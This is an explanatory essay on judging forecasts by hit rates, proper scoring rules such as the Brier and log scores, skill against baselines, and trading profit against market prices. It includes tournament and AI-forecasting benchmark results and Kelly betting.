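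Its theory requires returns with a finite variance, which rules out a tail index of 2 or less, and even above 2 a few large moves can decide the result. Neither test can assess the trader who expected a rise and bet on a fall, because that trader was short every week and both statistics are undefined when the position never changes. The tests measure timing, and the trader's profit came from holding one position throughout.

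### Direction, errors and profit

Economists had a practical reason to care about direction, because firms were paying for professional forecasts that were often no better than a naive model by the usual error measures. Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, suspected that the error measures were at fault. They took forecasts of the interest rate on US Treasury bills and compared the profits from trading on them with measures such as the root-mean-squared error (the square root of the average squared miss). The relationship was very weak. According to Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, it was not statistically significant, and forecasts with larger errors often earned more. Accuracy on direction, by contrast, was significantly correlated with profit.

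This result follows partly from the trading rule. A trader who buys one contract whenever the forecast is "up" makes the same trade whether the predicted rise is tiny or huge, so the size of the error matters only when it changes the direction. The Economics Network's *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme case. A variable rises by 0.5 every period, one forecaster always predicts a fall of 0.5, and another always predicts a rise of 100.5. The second forecaster's errors are 100 times as large, but a trader would make money following the second and lose money following the first. A company budgeting for its interest bill would be much better off with the first. Leitch and Tanner's finding is therefore strong evidence about traders who take positions of fixed size, but little evidence about users whose costs grow with the error.

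Trading costs also raise the break-even rate. Dorfman and McIntosh generated artificial forecasts with a chosen hit rate and used them to trade one futures contract daily for a year, at $50 for each purchase and sale. They repeated this 5,000 times for each hit rate. To a trader almost indifferent to risk, the 1988 results were worth the following amounts.

| Hit rate | Corn | Soybeans |
|---|---|---|
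| 50% | −$6,181 | −$6,280 |
| 55% | −$1,699 | +$6,421 |
| 60% | +$2,503 | +$18,775 |

Random calls reverse the position on about half of the 250 trading days. These reversals cost about $6,250, which accounts for nearly all of the loss in the first row. Interpolating between the rows gives a break-even rate of correct calls of about 57% for corn and 52.5% for soybeans. The soybean rate is lower because soybean prices moved more that year, so each correct call earned more against the same cost.

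A more realistic trial in the same paper used three sources of hog-price forecasts over 64 quarters. Each quarter's trades followed the source that had done best over the previous four quarters. Choosing the source by squared error earned an average of $341 a quarter, and choosing it by past profit earned $669. This agrees with Leitch and Tanner about squared error, but not conclusively, because quarterly profits had a standard deviation of at least $2,000, which gives each average a standard error of at least $250.

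Recent trading records show why the hit rate must be reported with the break-even rate. In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,627 trades by four AI agents that their own company runs. About 82% of the trades were simulated at live prices.

| Agent | Hit rate | Break-even hit rate | Average profit per trade |
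|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 | 55.1% | 46.1% | +0.836% |
| Agent-4 | 50.8% | 48.0% | +0.062% |
| Agent-3 | 42.7% | 41.7% | +0.028% |
| Agent-1 | 42.5% | 44.6% | −0.043% |

Naja and colleagues stress that the margin over break-even ranks the agents by profit. This is partly arithmetic, because the margin is the average profit divided by W + L and so must have the same sign as the profit. The plain hit rate gives the same ranking, which fits Leitch and Tanner. But Agent-3 and Agent-1 have nearly equal hit rates, and only one of them made money. Even after 1,507 trades, Agent-1's hit rate is within the margin of error of its break-even rate.

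A hit rate near 50% can also accompany a large profit. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* reports a live pilot on the prediction market Kalshi in which an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 won 50.9% of the time over 129 markets and returned 24.2%, excluding extreme results. The break-even hit rate for a contract that pays $1 equals its price, so a buyer who pays 30 cents needs to be right only 30% of the time.

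Good traders can be wrong more often than right, and trend-following funds are the largest example. Most trend-following strategies lose on more than half their trades, and some on as many as 70%, according to *Following the Trend*. In one strategy the book analyses, winning trades lasted about ten weeks and losing trades two. Potters and Bouchaud simulated a simple trend-following strategy on the Swiss franc against the dollar from 1985 to 2005 and found that about 60% of trades lost. Investors still had $340 billion in managed futures funds, many of which follow trends, at the end of 2024, according to *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems* (Sepp and Lucic, 2026). Sepp and Lucic also prove that a standard trend-following system's returns are skewed towards occasional large gains even when prices contain no trends to exploit, so a low hit rate is no better evidence of skill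 than a high one.

The funds' returns have to be judged separately. Top Traders Unplugged's *The Enduring Case for Trend Following* (2026), an industry publication, reports that an index of these funds gained an average of 6.3% in the ten worst quarters for shares since 1987, when shares fell 16.7% on average. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) finds that almost all of the decline in short-term trend following's performance since 2008 came from days when prices moved by more than one standard deviation, while profits on days with small price moves did not change. A tally that gave every day equal weight could easily have failed to show this decline.

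## Scoring stated probabilities with the Brier score and other proper rules

Unlike the hit rate, a scoring rule takes account of confidence, but forecasters may still gain by stating something other than what they believe. Loveday, Taggart and Khanarmuei (2023) call the choice between an honest forecast and a high-scoring one the "forecaster's dilemma" in *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts*, a guide from Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. A proper score removes this dilemma.

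### Which scores make honesty the best policy

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and states f. The Brier score is (1 − f)² if the event happens and f² if it does not, so the forecaster expects a score of

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = f² − 2pf + p

= (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term depends on f. It is zero when f = p and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by stating p. Small departures from p add little to the penalty. For example, someone who believes 70% but states 75% raises their expected score from 0.21 to 0.2125.

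Under the log score, where higher is better, the forecaster expects p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f). The slope of this expression with respect to f is

p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = (p − f) / (f(1 − f)),

which is positive when f is below p and negative when f is above it. The expected score therefore peaks at f = p.

Absolute error looks just as reasonable but fails the test. Its expected value is

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = p + (1 − 2p)f,

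a straight line in f, so the lowest point is at one end. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an error of 0.42 from saying 70% and 0.30 from saying 100%. An evaluator who graded people this way would be training them to exaggerate.

The hit rate is proper, since forecasters can't expect to raise it by calling an event they think unlikely. But a forecaster who believes 70% has the same expected hit rate if they say 99%. The Brier and log scores are *strictly* proper, meaning that stating any probability other than the one you believe makes your expected score worse. This holds only for the expected score, so if a contest pays only the winner, a forecaster who has fallen behind may do better to gamble on extreme probabilities.

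The Brier and log scores differ most near 0% and 100%. If an event happens after one forecaster said 1% and another said 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. A forecaster who said 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can offset.

Readers of published Brier scores also need to check which scale was used. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for "it happens" and "it does not", so its scores are twice those on the common scale. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 on the common scale and 0.5 on the original one.

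### Calibration, resolution and base uncertainty

You can't tell from a single Brier score what a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into parts, and ten forecasts are enough to illustrate the method.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% |

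The squared errors are 0.04 for each of the three events forecast at 80% and 0.64 for the two that failed to happen. In the other group they are 0.64 for the one event and 0.04 for each of the four non-events. They add up to 2.20, so the Brier score is 0.22. Murphy's formula is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

*Calibration error* is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. Here it is (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0²)/10 = 0.02, all from the forecasts of 80%. *Resolution* is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency of 40%. Here it is (5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.04. *Base uncertainty* depends only on the outcomes and equals 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. Together, 0.02 − 0.04 + 0.24 gives 0.22 again.

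If the forecaster had said 60% instead of 80%, the score would have been 0.20. But it may be unfair to criticize the 80% forecast, because even if 80% was exactly right, three or fewer events out of five would happen 26% of the time.

Forecasters need more than good calibration. Someone who said 40% every time would have had perfect calibration, no resolution and a score of 0.24. Ranking events correctly by likelihood isn't enough either. Loveday and colleagues simulated events with true probabilities between 0 and 50%, averaging 12.5%. One forecaster stated the true probabilities, one halved them and one doubled them. All three ranked the events in the same order, so two measures popular with storm forecasters rated them equally. Their Brier scores were 0.100, 0.106 and 0.125. Forecasting the 12.5% average for every event would have scored 0.109, which is better than the forecaster who doubled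 the probabilities.

Most forecasters use many different probabilities, and an evaluator has to group them before comparing them with frequencies. Loveday and colleagues warn that small changes in the grouping can drastically change the results. They recommend fitting the non-decreasing curve that best converts the stated probabilities into observed frequencies. For any proper score, the calibration error is then how much applying the curve improves the score, and the resolution is how much better the corrected forecasts score than the best constant forecast.

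One study scored a summer of thunderstorm forecasts for the tropical waters north of Australia. Meteorologists improved the automated forecasts by editing them, mainly by correcting their calibration rather than by better distinguishing stormy days from quiet ones. Even so, the edited forecasts scored only about as well as always forecasting the same probability.

### Skill against a baseline

A *skill score* expresses the improvement over a baseline as a share of the baseline's score:

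skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

In the ten-forecast example, always saying 40% scores 0.24, so the forecaster's skill relative to that baseline is 1 − 0.22/0.24 = 8%. A skill of zero means the forecaster did no better than the baseline, and a negative skill means they did worse. This baseline is slightly too strong because it uses the exact frequency of events, which nobody knows until the questions have closed. A market price is usually a much harder baseline to beat.

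Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five language models 300 questions from the Kalshi exchange, without letting them search for information. About 40% of the questions ended in "yes", so the baseline of always forecasting that share had a Brier score of 0.241. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227, a skill score of 5.7%, and the other four models had negative skill. GPT-5.2 came last with a Brier score of 0.433, a skill score of −80%.

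Nel concludes that the models are overconfident and that extended reasoning makes calibration worse, but at least two of the bad scores, those of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, seem to reflect a misread instruction more than poor forecasting. Each model had to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a number below 50 only once in 300 questions. If those numbers were real probabilities of "yes", it was predicting "yes" almost every time and would have been right about 41% of the time. But its yes-or-no answers were right 65% of the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then given a high number, probably meaning confidence in the "no". The corresponding figures are 46% and 64% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but 66% and 69% for Claude Opus 4.5. An evaluator can catch this problem by checking that the probabilities and the yes-or-no answers agree.

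### A proper score is an average of users' losses

Brier scores can be translated exactly into money. A user who can pay C to prevent a loss of L has an action threshold of c = C/L. Compared with someone who knew the outcome in advance, this user wastes C after a false alarm and loses an extra L − C after a miss. As fractions of L, these amounts are c and 1 − c. For the householder with the flood boards, the two mistakes cost $200 and $4,800, or 0.04 and 0.96 of the possible loss.

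Now suppose that many users rely on the same forecast f, and that their thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each acts if f is above their own threshold. If the event happens, everyone with a threshold above f has missed it, and the average loss is

∫ (1 − c) dc, taken from f to 1, = (1 − f)²/2.

If the event does not happen, everyone with a threshold below f has acted for nothing, and the average loss is

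∫ c dc, taken from 0 to f, = f²/2.

In both cases this is half the Brier score. If each threshold instead gets the weight 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals become

∫ (1/c) dc, taken from f to 1, = −ln f

∫ (1/(1 − c)) dc, taken from 0 to f, = −ln(1 − f),

which is the log score with its sign reversed. (The log score also measures how fast a bettor's wealth grows.)

Apart from technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted average of these threshold losses, and every set of non-negative weights gives a proper score. The hit rate is also such an average, but with all its weight on a threshold of 50%, so it ignores the difference between 51% and 99%. The general result dates from work by Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, which Mark Schervish extended in 1989. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) proved similar results for forecasts of averages and quantiles in *Of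 Quantiles and Expectiles*.

A proper score is therefore a form of average P&L over a population of yes-or-no decision makers. The losses are shortfalls from what perfect foresight would have earned. That benchmark is the same for every forecaster, so ranking forecasters by average shortfall also ranks them by average profit. This answers only part of Taleb's complaint that such scores have nothing to do with payoffs, because each decision maker in the calculation faces a fixed loss and counts equally whether that loss is $50 or $50 million.

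The result also explains why the trader expected a rise but bet on a fall. A short position loses 1 if the market rises and gains 10 if it falls, so the threshold for going short is a 1/11, or about 9%, chance of a fall. The trader put that chance at 30% and the pessimist at 70%. Both are above the threshold, so the two forecasts are equally good for this decision, and they led to equal profits. The buyer had the same forecast as the trader but lost money by buying when it favoured going short, a mistake that no score for probabilities can detect.

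The Brier score gives equal weight to every probability threshold for acting, which is itself a choice, although Tetlock and colleagues describe Brier scoring as "value-neutral". Half the weight falls on thresholds above 50%, which belong to users for whom acting costs more than half of what it saves. Only 1% falls on thresholds below 1%, where many decisions about disasters lie. The log score gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 9%.

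These weights can change a ranking. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) reports that the Brier and log scores disagree about which of two solar-flare forecasting systems, ASSA and MCSTAT, is better. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), which compares rules for combining several people's probabilities, notes that the two scores can rank those rules differently for the same reason. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) proposes choosing the weights to match the thresholds that matter in the clinic.

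### Scoring for a user with a known threshold

An evaluator who doesn't know the weights can plot each forecaster's average loss against the threshold. Ehm and colleagues named this plot the Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy, who pointed out in 1977 that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the score. If one forecaster's curve is lower at every threshold, that forecaster wins under every proper score. If the curves cross, the winner depends on which proper score is used.

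Suppose two forecasters advised the householder for 200 weeks. One flood occurred in the 100 dry weeks, and 40 occurred in the 100 wet weeks.

| | Forecast in dry weeks | Forecast in wet weeks | Brier score | Householder's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 5% | 40% | 0.126 | $40,000 |
| Second forecaster | 1% | 60% | 0.145 | $25,000 |

The first forecaster has the better Brier and log scores. But this forecaster's 5% is above the householder's 4% threshold, so someone following the forecasts puts up the boards every week and spends $40,000 over the 200 weeks. Someone following the second forecaster puts them up only in the wet weeks, spends $20,000 and suffers one $5,000 flood. The second forecaster's exaggeration in the wet weeks costs nothing, since 40% and 60% both lead to the same action.

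A user with one known threshold should therefore score forecasters at that threshold, adding c for each false alarm and 1 − c for each miss. The first forecaster has 159 false alarms and scores 159 × 0.04 = 6.36. The second has 60 false alarms and one miss, and scores 60 × 0.04 + 0.96 = 3.36. These scores are in units of the $5,000 loss, so the difference of 3 matches the $15,000 difference in cost.

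Often the user knows only a range for the threshold, such as 2% to 6%. If every value in the range is equally plausible, the evaluator can replace any forecast below 2% with 2% and any forecast above 6% with 6%, then calculate the Brier score as usual. This removes differences outside the range and ranks forecasters exactly as the threshold losses would. In the flood example, the second forecaster gets the best score under this method.

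Such reversals occur in practice. Loveday and colleagues found that the Bureau's official forecasts of the next day's thunderstorms did at least as well as the automated ones at most thresholds, but did worse at thresholds between 22% and 29%. They attribute this to a habit of lowering forecasts to just under 30% to match an outlook that described storms as "possible" rather than "likely". An event organiser who cancels at a 40% chance of storms should therefore have used the official forecast, while one who cancels at 25% should have used the automated one.

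Brier scores differ most from payoffs when probabilities are small. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 1%, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 1%. Their expected Brier scores differ by (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.000081, which is also the penalty for saying 50.9% instead of 50% about a fair coin. Yet a user who can pay $500 to prevent a loss of $100,000 would do so only if the forecast were above 0.5%. That user would pay after hearing the 1% forecast but not the 0.1% forecast, and not paying costs $1,000 on average, twice the cost of prevention.

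The log score penalizes this error much more heavily. Its expected gap is 0.01 × ln(10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.014, about the penalty for saying a fair coin has a 58% chance of landing heads. Tetlock and colleagues suggest logarithmic scoring for this kind of forecast, although part of the dispute over tournaments and tail risk concerns damage that no score for a single yes-or-no event can measure. The log score also can't make up for missing data. Over 100 such forecasts there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens, and then the forecaster who said 0.1% gets a better score under both rules than one who said 1%.

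### What the IARPA tournaments established

The best-known use of Brier scores is a series of four forecasting tournaments sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on 100 to 150 political and economic questions a year, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. A forecast stayed in force until the forecaster changed it or the question closed, and the score for a question was the average of the daily scores, which rewarded people who were right early.

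The Good Judgment Project, the team Tetlock helped lead, also ran an experiment inside the tournament, randomly assigning volunteers to a control group or to training that took less than an hour. The training included how to start from the frequency of similar past events, average independent estimates and avoid common biases. The scores below use Brier's original scale, on which always forecasting 50% earns a score of 0.5.

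| Tournament | Control group | Trained in probability | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2012–13 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 2013–14 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 2014–15 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that the training worked, and the difference was statistically significant every year. It is less clear which lesson helped. In the last year, trained forecasters who said they had compared the question with similar past cases scored better than the others. But they chose when to make these comparisons, and may have done so on questions where good ones were easy to find.

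Besides training people, the team promoted the top 2% of forecasters to an elite group, the "superforecasters", and used statistical methods to combine individual forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues report that the team's Brier scores on more than 400 questions were 25% to 70% lower than those of IARPA's control group, the rival teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts who could see classified information. They were describing their own programme, but IARPA collected and scored the forecasts.

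The tournaments showed that some people are reliably better than others at putting probabilities on political events, and that a short course improves people's forecasts. The organisers chose questions that would close soon and that experts placed between 10% and 90% likely, so the results provide little evidence about forecasts of events with a probability of 1%. The scores are also averages over all thresholds, so they don't directly measure how well the forecasts serve a user with a particular threshold.

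### Why scores from different questions cannot be compared

Scores in the table of training results can't be compared directly across years, because each year had its own questions and some questions are much easier than others. The untrained forecasters of 2013–14 scored 0.34, the same as the trained forecasters of the year before, but the two groups weren't necessarily equally good. Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer. Chang and colleagues therefore compared each forecaster's score on a question with the average score on that question before combining the results.

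Tests of language models show how far raw scores can mislead.

| Source of questions | Forecaster | Brier score | Score of a constant base-rate forecast | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nel | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 0.227 | 0.241 | 6% |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Claude Opus 4.1, no search | 0.183 | 0.216 | 15% |
| Ye and colleagues, balanced set | Qwen3-32B, with search | 0.179 | 0.250 | 28% |
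| Ye and colleagues, full pool | Constant 17% | 0.140 | 0.140 | 0% |

The forecaster with the best raw Brier score has no skill. This forecaster gives every question a 17% chance of "yes" and, because 83% of the full pool ended in "no", scores 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14.

Skill scores remove this distortion but leave others. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, could search Reddit posts up to the day before each question closed, and Ye and colleagues had kept only questions on which those posts strongly supported the eventual outcome. This selection probably improves the score of any model that can search, so the 28% does not show that Qwen3-32B forecasts better than the Claude models. Their comparison of each model with and without search on the same questions is more reliable. Searching improved the Brier scores of eight of the nine models, and lowered Qwen3-32B's from 0.234 to 0.179.

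Subject matter also has a large effect on scores. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on 34 geopolitical questions and 0.205 on 243 sports questions. The largest difference the study found between two Claude models on the same questions was 0.009. A change in the mix of topics could easily hide or reverse a difference that small.

As with hit rates, the best way to compare forecasters is to score them on the same questions and average the differences in score. If they answered different questions, the evaluator has to adjust the scores for difficulty, and the comparison is only as reliable as the estimate of difficulty.

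### Language models against skilled forecasters in 2026

ForecastBench, a public test run by the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute, depends on such an adjustment. It draws "market" questions from prediction platforms and generates "dataset" questions automatically from data such as economic statistics and share prices. Its human benchmark is a group of superforecasters who answered questions in 2024. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the latest models have answered none of the same questions as that first group. The leaderboard now converts the adjusted scores into an index on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

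Models have been catching up quickly with superforecasters on this measure. In October 2025 the superforecasters led every model with an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025). The best model later trailed them by 0.017, about as much as models had improved in the previous year, and the institute projected that models would match them in November 2026.

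In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system, which searches for information and combines the forecasts of several models, was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. Another 17 entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary table of dataset questions.

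Calling the AI systems "indistinguishable" from the superforecasters is a weaker claim than calling them equal. The p-value for the Google DeepMind system was 0.14, so a deficit as large as the one observed would appear about one time in seven even if the system were as accurate as the superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41. The institute says the results fit parity better than a lead for the AI systems.

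Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the IARPA team, has raised stronger objections. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) argues that the comparison is partly an extrapolation, that developers now know what kinds of question to expect, and that the superforecasters had to answer a great many questions in a short time. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that with so many systems entering, one was bound to pass the human mark by luck eventually. The company sells human forecasts and has an interest in the answer, but the point about extrapolation is sound, and the institute accepts it. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

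A separate test by the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids that problem by comparing people and machines directly. It uses a version of the log score to compare a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals won by 0.26 points a question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

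The two tests use different questions, people and proper scores, but in both the best systems now score about as well as skilled humans. Alexander (2026) goes a little further in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, saying that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. The choice of system still matters a great deal. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12 points a question, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

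## Turning a better probability into profit against a market price

A prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who buys one at a price of q gains 1 − q if the event happens and loses q if it doesn't. If the true probability is p*, the expected profit per contract is

p*(1 − q) − (1 − p*)q = p* − q.

A trader who thinks the price is too high can buy the "No" contract for 1 − q, for an expected gain of q − p*. The trader's own forecast, p, affects expected profit only by determining which contract the trader buys and how many. The Brier and log scores, by contrast, depend on the forecast and the outcome, not on the price.

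### A better score and a worse bet

Suppose an event has a true probability of 60% and the contract costs 50 cents. Forecaster A says 45% and forecaster B says 90%, and each buys one contract.

| | Forecast | Expected Brier score | Contract bought | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 0.2625 | No | −$0.10 |
| B | 90% | 0.33 | Yes | +$0.10 |
| Market price | 50% | 0.25 | | |

A has the better score but loses money, because A's forecast of 45% is on the wrong side of the price. B exaggerates badly but is on the right side, and a single contract pays B the same as it would pay someone who said 51%.

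Neither forecaster is as accurate as the price. A more accurate forecast would have to be between 50% and 70%, and a forecaster with any such forecast would buy Yes. So on a single yes-or-no question, a forecaster who is more accurate than the price has a positive expected profit before costs.

That stops being true when a forecaster answers many questions and bets the same amount on each. Take eleven contracts that all cost 50 cents. On the first, the true probability is 80% and the forecaster says 80%. On each of the other ten, it is 55% and the forecaster says 49%. The forecaster's average Brier score is better than the market's, because the market is off by 30 points on the first contract and the forecaster's errors on the other ten are only one point larger than the market's. But if the forecaster buys one "yes" contract on the first question and one "no" contract on each of the others,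 the expected gain is $0.30 on the first and the expected loss is 10 × $0.05 = $0.50 on the rest. Betting in proportion to the disagreement with the price, with 30 contracts on the first question and one on each of the others, would have an expected profit of $9.00 − $0.50 = $8.50.

### Sizing bets by the disagreement

In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues prove that sizing bets in this way always turns a better score into an expected profit if trading costs are low enough. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line of algebra. Let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Then

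2(p − q)(x − q) = [(q − x)² − (p − x)²] + (p − q)².

The left-hand side is the profit from buying 2(p − q) contracts at price q, where a negative number means buying No. The bracket is the *score gap*, the amount by which the forecaster's squared error is smaller than the market's. The last term is the *divergence* between the forecast and the price. The equation holds whichever way the event turns out, so it applies to past results as well as to expectations. A forecaster whose Brier score over a year was lower than the market's would have made money with these bets, before costs.

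Every proper scoring rule has a similar equation. Let G(p) be the score a forecaster expects if the stated probabilities p are correct, and let ∇G be its slope with respect to each probability. The trader buys ∇G(p) − ∇G(q) contracts on each outcome, and

expected profit = score gap + divergence − liquidity loss.

The divergence here is G(q) − G(p) − ∇G(p)·(q − p), which is never negative. The *liquidity loss* is the extra cost of a large order. If sellers offer 100 contracts at 50 cents and another 100 at 52 cents, someone who buys 200 pays $2 more than if all 200 were offered at 50 cents.

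In the example, Gu and colleagues use Brier's original scale, which adds the squared errors for both outcomes. B's probabilities are (0.9, 0.1), the market prices are (0.5, 0.5) and the true probabilities are (0.6, 0.4).

- B's bets are 2 × (0.4, −0.4) = (0.8, −0.8). Selling a No contract is equivalent to buying a Yes, so B in effect buys 1.6 Yes contracts and expects to gain 1.6 × 0.10 = 0.16.
- The score gap is (0.1² + 0.1²) − (0.3² + 0.3²) = −0.16.
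- The divergence is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32.

The last two add up to 0.16, as they should. For A, the score gap of −0.025 and the divergence of 0.005 add up to −0.02, a loss of 0.02.

B makes money because the true probability is on B's side of the price, not just because B disagrees with the market. If the price is exactly right, the expected score gap is the negative of the divergence, so the two cancel and B's expected profit is zero.

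The liquidity loss can also wipe out B's profit. Some older prediction markets used an *automated market maker*, a formula that sells contracts to anyone and raises the price as they buy. The standard strategy is to buy until the price equals your forecast. If the formula is based on the Brier score, B pushes the price from 50 to 90 cents and pays an average of 70 cents for contracts worth 60. On 1.6 contracts, that is an expected loss of 0.16, exactly the score gap. Profit and score therefore agree in these markets. They can differ on Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders buy from one another and a small order may hardly move the price.

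### What the two theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* covers any strictly proper score. If a forecaster's expected score is better than the market's, and the divergence is at least as large as the liquidity loss, bets sized by that score's formula have a positive expected profit. The forecaster doesn't need to know the true probability.

By the second theorem, no essentially different formula gives this guarantee. A formula is not essentially different if it only doubles every bet, adds one contract on every outcome (a bundle that costs $1 and pays $1), or makes changes that vanish as the forecast approaches the price. With any other formula, a forecaster can beat the market's score and still lose money on average for some combination of forecast, price and truth, even without trading costs.

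For a single yes-or-no question, this second result rules out few betting rules, because any rule that buys on the forecaster's side of the price works. It matters more when an event has several possible outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, three outcomes cost 10, 89 and 1 cents, a forecaster gives them 61%, 39% and 0%, and the true probabilities are 5%, 10% and 85%. The forecast is poor, but its Brier score is better than the market's. A trader who buys only the first outcome, where the forecast and the price differ most, pays 10 cents for something worth 5. A trader who makes Brier-sized bets also buys the first outcome, but sells the second for 89 cents when it is worth 10, and has an expected profit of 0.72.

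Both theorems address whether expected profit is positive, not how large it will be or how much a trader could lose along the way. The formula for the number of contracts doesn't account for how much money the trader has. A forecaster also can't check the main condition in advance, because nobody observes the true probability. A good past record against the price is evidence of an edge but doesn't guarantee that the edge will continue.

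Real markets also have a *spread* between buying and selling prices. If a Yes contract costs 52 cents and a No contract costs 51, someone who thinks the chance is between 49% and 52% should not bet. Comparing forecasts with the midpoint between the buying and selling prices therefore overstates how much of a forecaster's edge is tradable.

### Kelly betting and the log score

So far the size of a bet has not depended on the trader's wealth. A *Kelly bettor* reinvests, choosing stakes to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) explains that, over a long enough series of bets, a Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than someone with the same information who bets differently.

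In a market without a spread, the rule is to divide your wealth between the outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Someone with wealth W who puts pW on Yes gets pW/q contracts. If the event happens, the No contracts are worthless and the bettor's wealth is multiplied by p/q. If it doesn't, the multiple is (1 − p)/(1 − q). In the first case the logarithm of wealth changes by

ln(p/q) = ln p − ln q,

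which is the forecaster's log score minus the market's, and the same is true in the second case. A Kelly bettor's average growth rate is therefore the log-score gap. Because the log score is proper, it is highest when p is the true probability.

B puts 90% of their wealth on Yes and 10% on No, which amounts to staking 80% on Yes and keeping the rest in cash. (The usual formula for the stake when p is above q is (p − q)/(1 − q).) B's wealth is multiplied by 1.8 after a win and by 0.2 after a loss, so the average growth is

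0.6 × ln 1.8 + 0.4 × ln 0.2 = −0.29

per bet. If B wins six bets out of ten, as expected, $100 shrinks to about $5.

B's *average* wealth still grows by 16% a bet, since 0.6 × 1.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 1.16. After ten bets the average is $441. But B has only a 17% chance of being ahead by then, and about half of that average comes from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten.

The same two forecasters thus do better or worse depending on how they bet.

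| Bet-sizing rule | A's expected result | B's expected result | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One contract | −0.10 | +0.10 | Which side of the price the forecast is on |
| Brier-sized bets at a fixed price | −0.02 | +0.16 | Brier-score gap plus divergence |
| Brier-sized bets with a market maker | −0.025 | −0.16 | Brier-score gap |
| Kelly stakes (average log growth) | −0.025 | −0.29 | Log-score gap |

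To predict a trader's profit from a score, an evaluator therefore has to know how the trader sizes bets. The log-score gap is enough for a Kelly bettor, but if the trader always buys one contract, neither score can replace knowing which side of the price each forecast was on.

Many gamblers stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, which has the same effect as moving the forecast part of the way towards the price. If B staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, 20% of wealth instead of 80%, the stake would be the same as if B had forecast 60%, and B's wealth would grow by about 2% a bet. If B staked half the Kelly amount, B's wealth would shrink slightly over time.

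Gu and colleagues give an example in which a forecaster with a slightly better Brier score than the market expects to lose 28% of the stake when betting by the Kelly rule. Contracts on three outcomes cost 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecaster gives the outcomes probabilities of 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%. The loss is less surprising given the forecaster's log score, which is much worse than the market's, by 0.64, because it heavily penalises giving the likeliest outcome only 4%. A Kelly bettor who beats the market on the log score has a positive expected profit, because if the logarithm of wealth grows on average, so does wealth itself.

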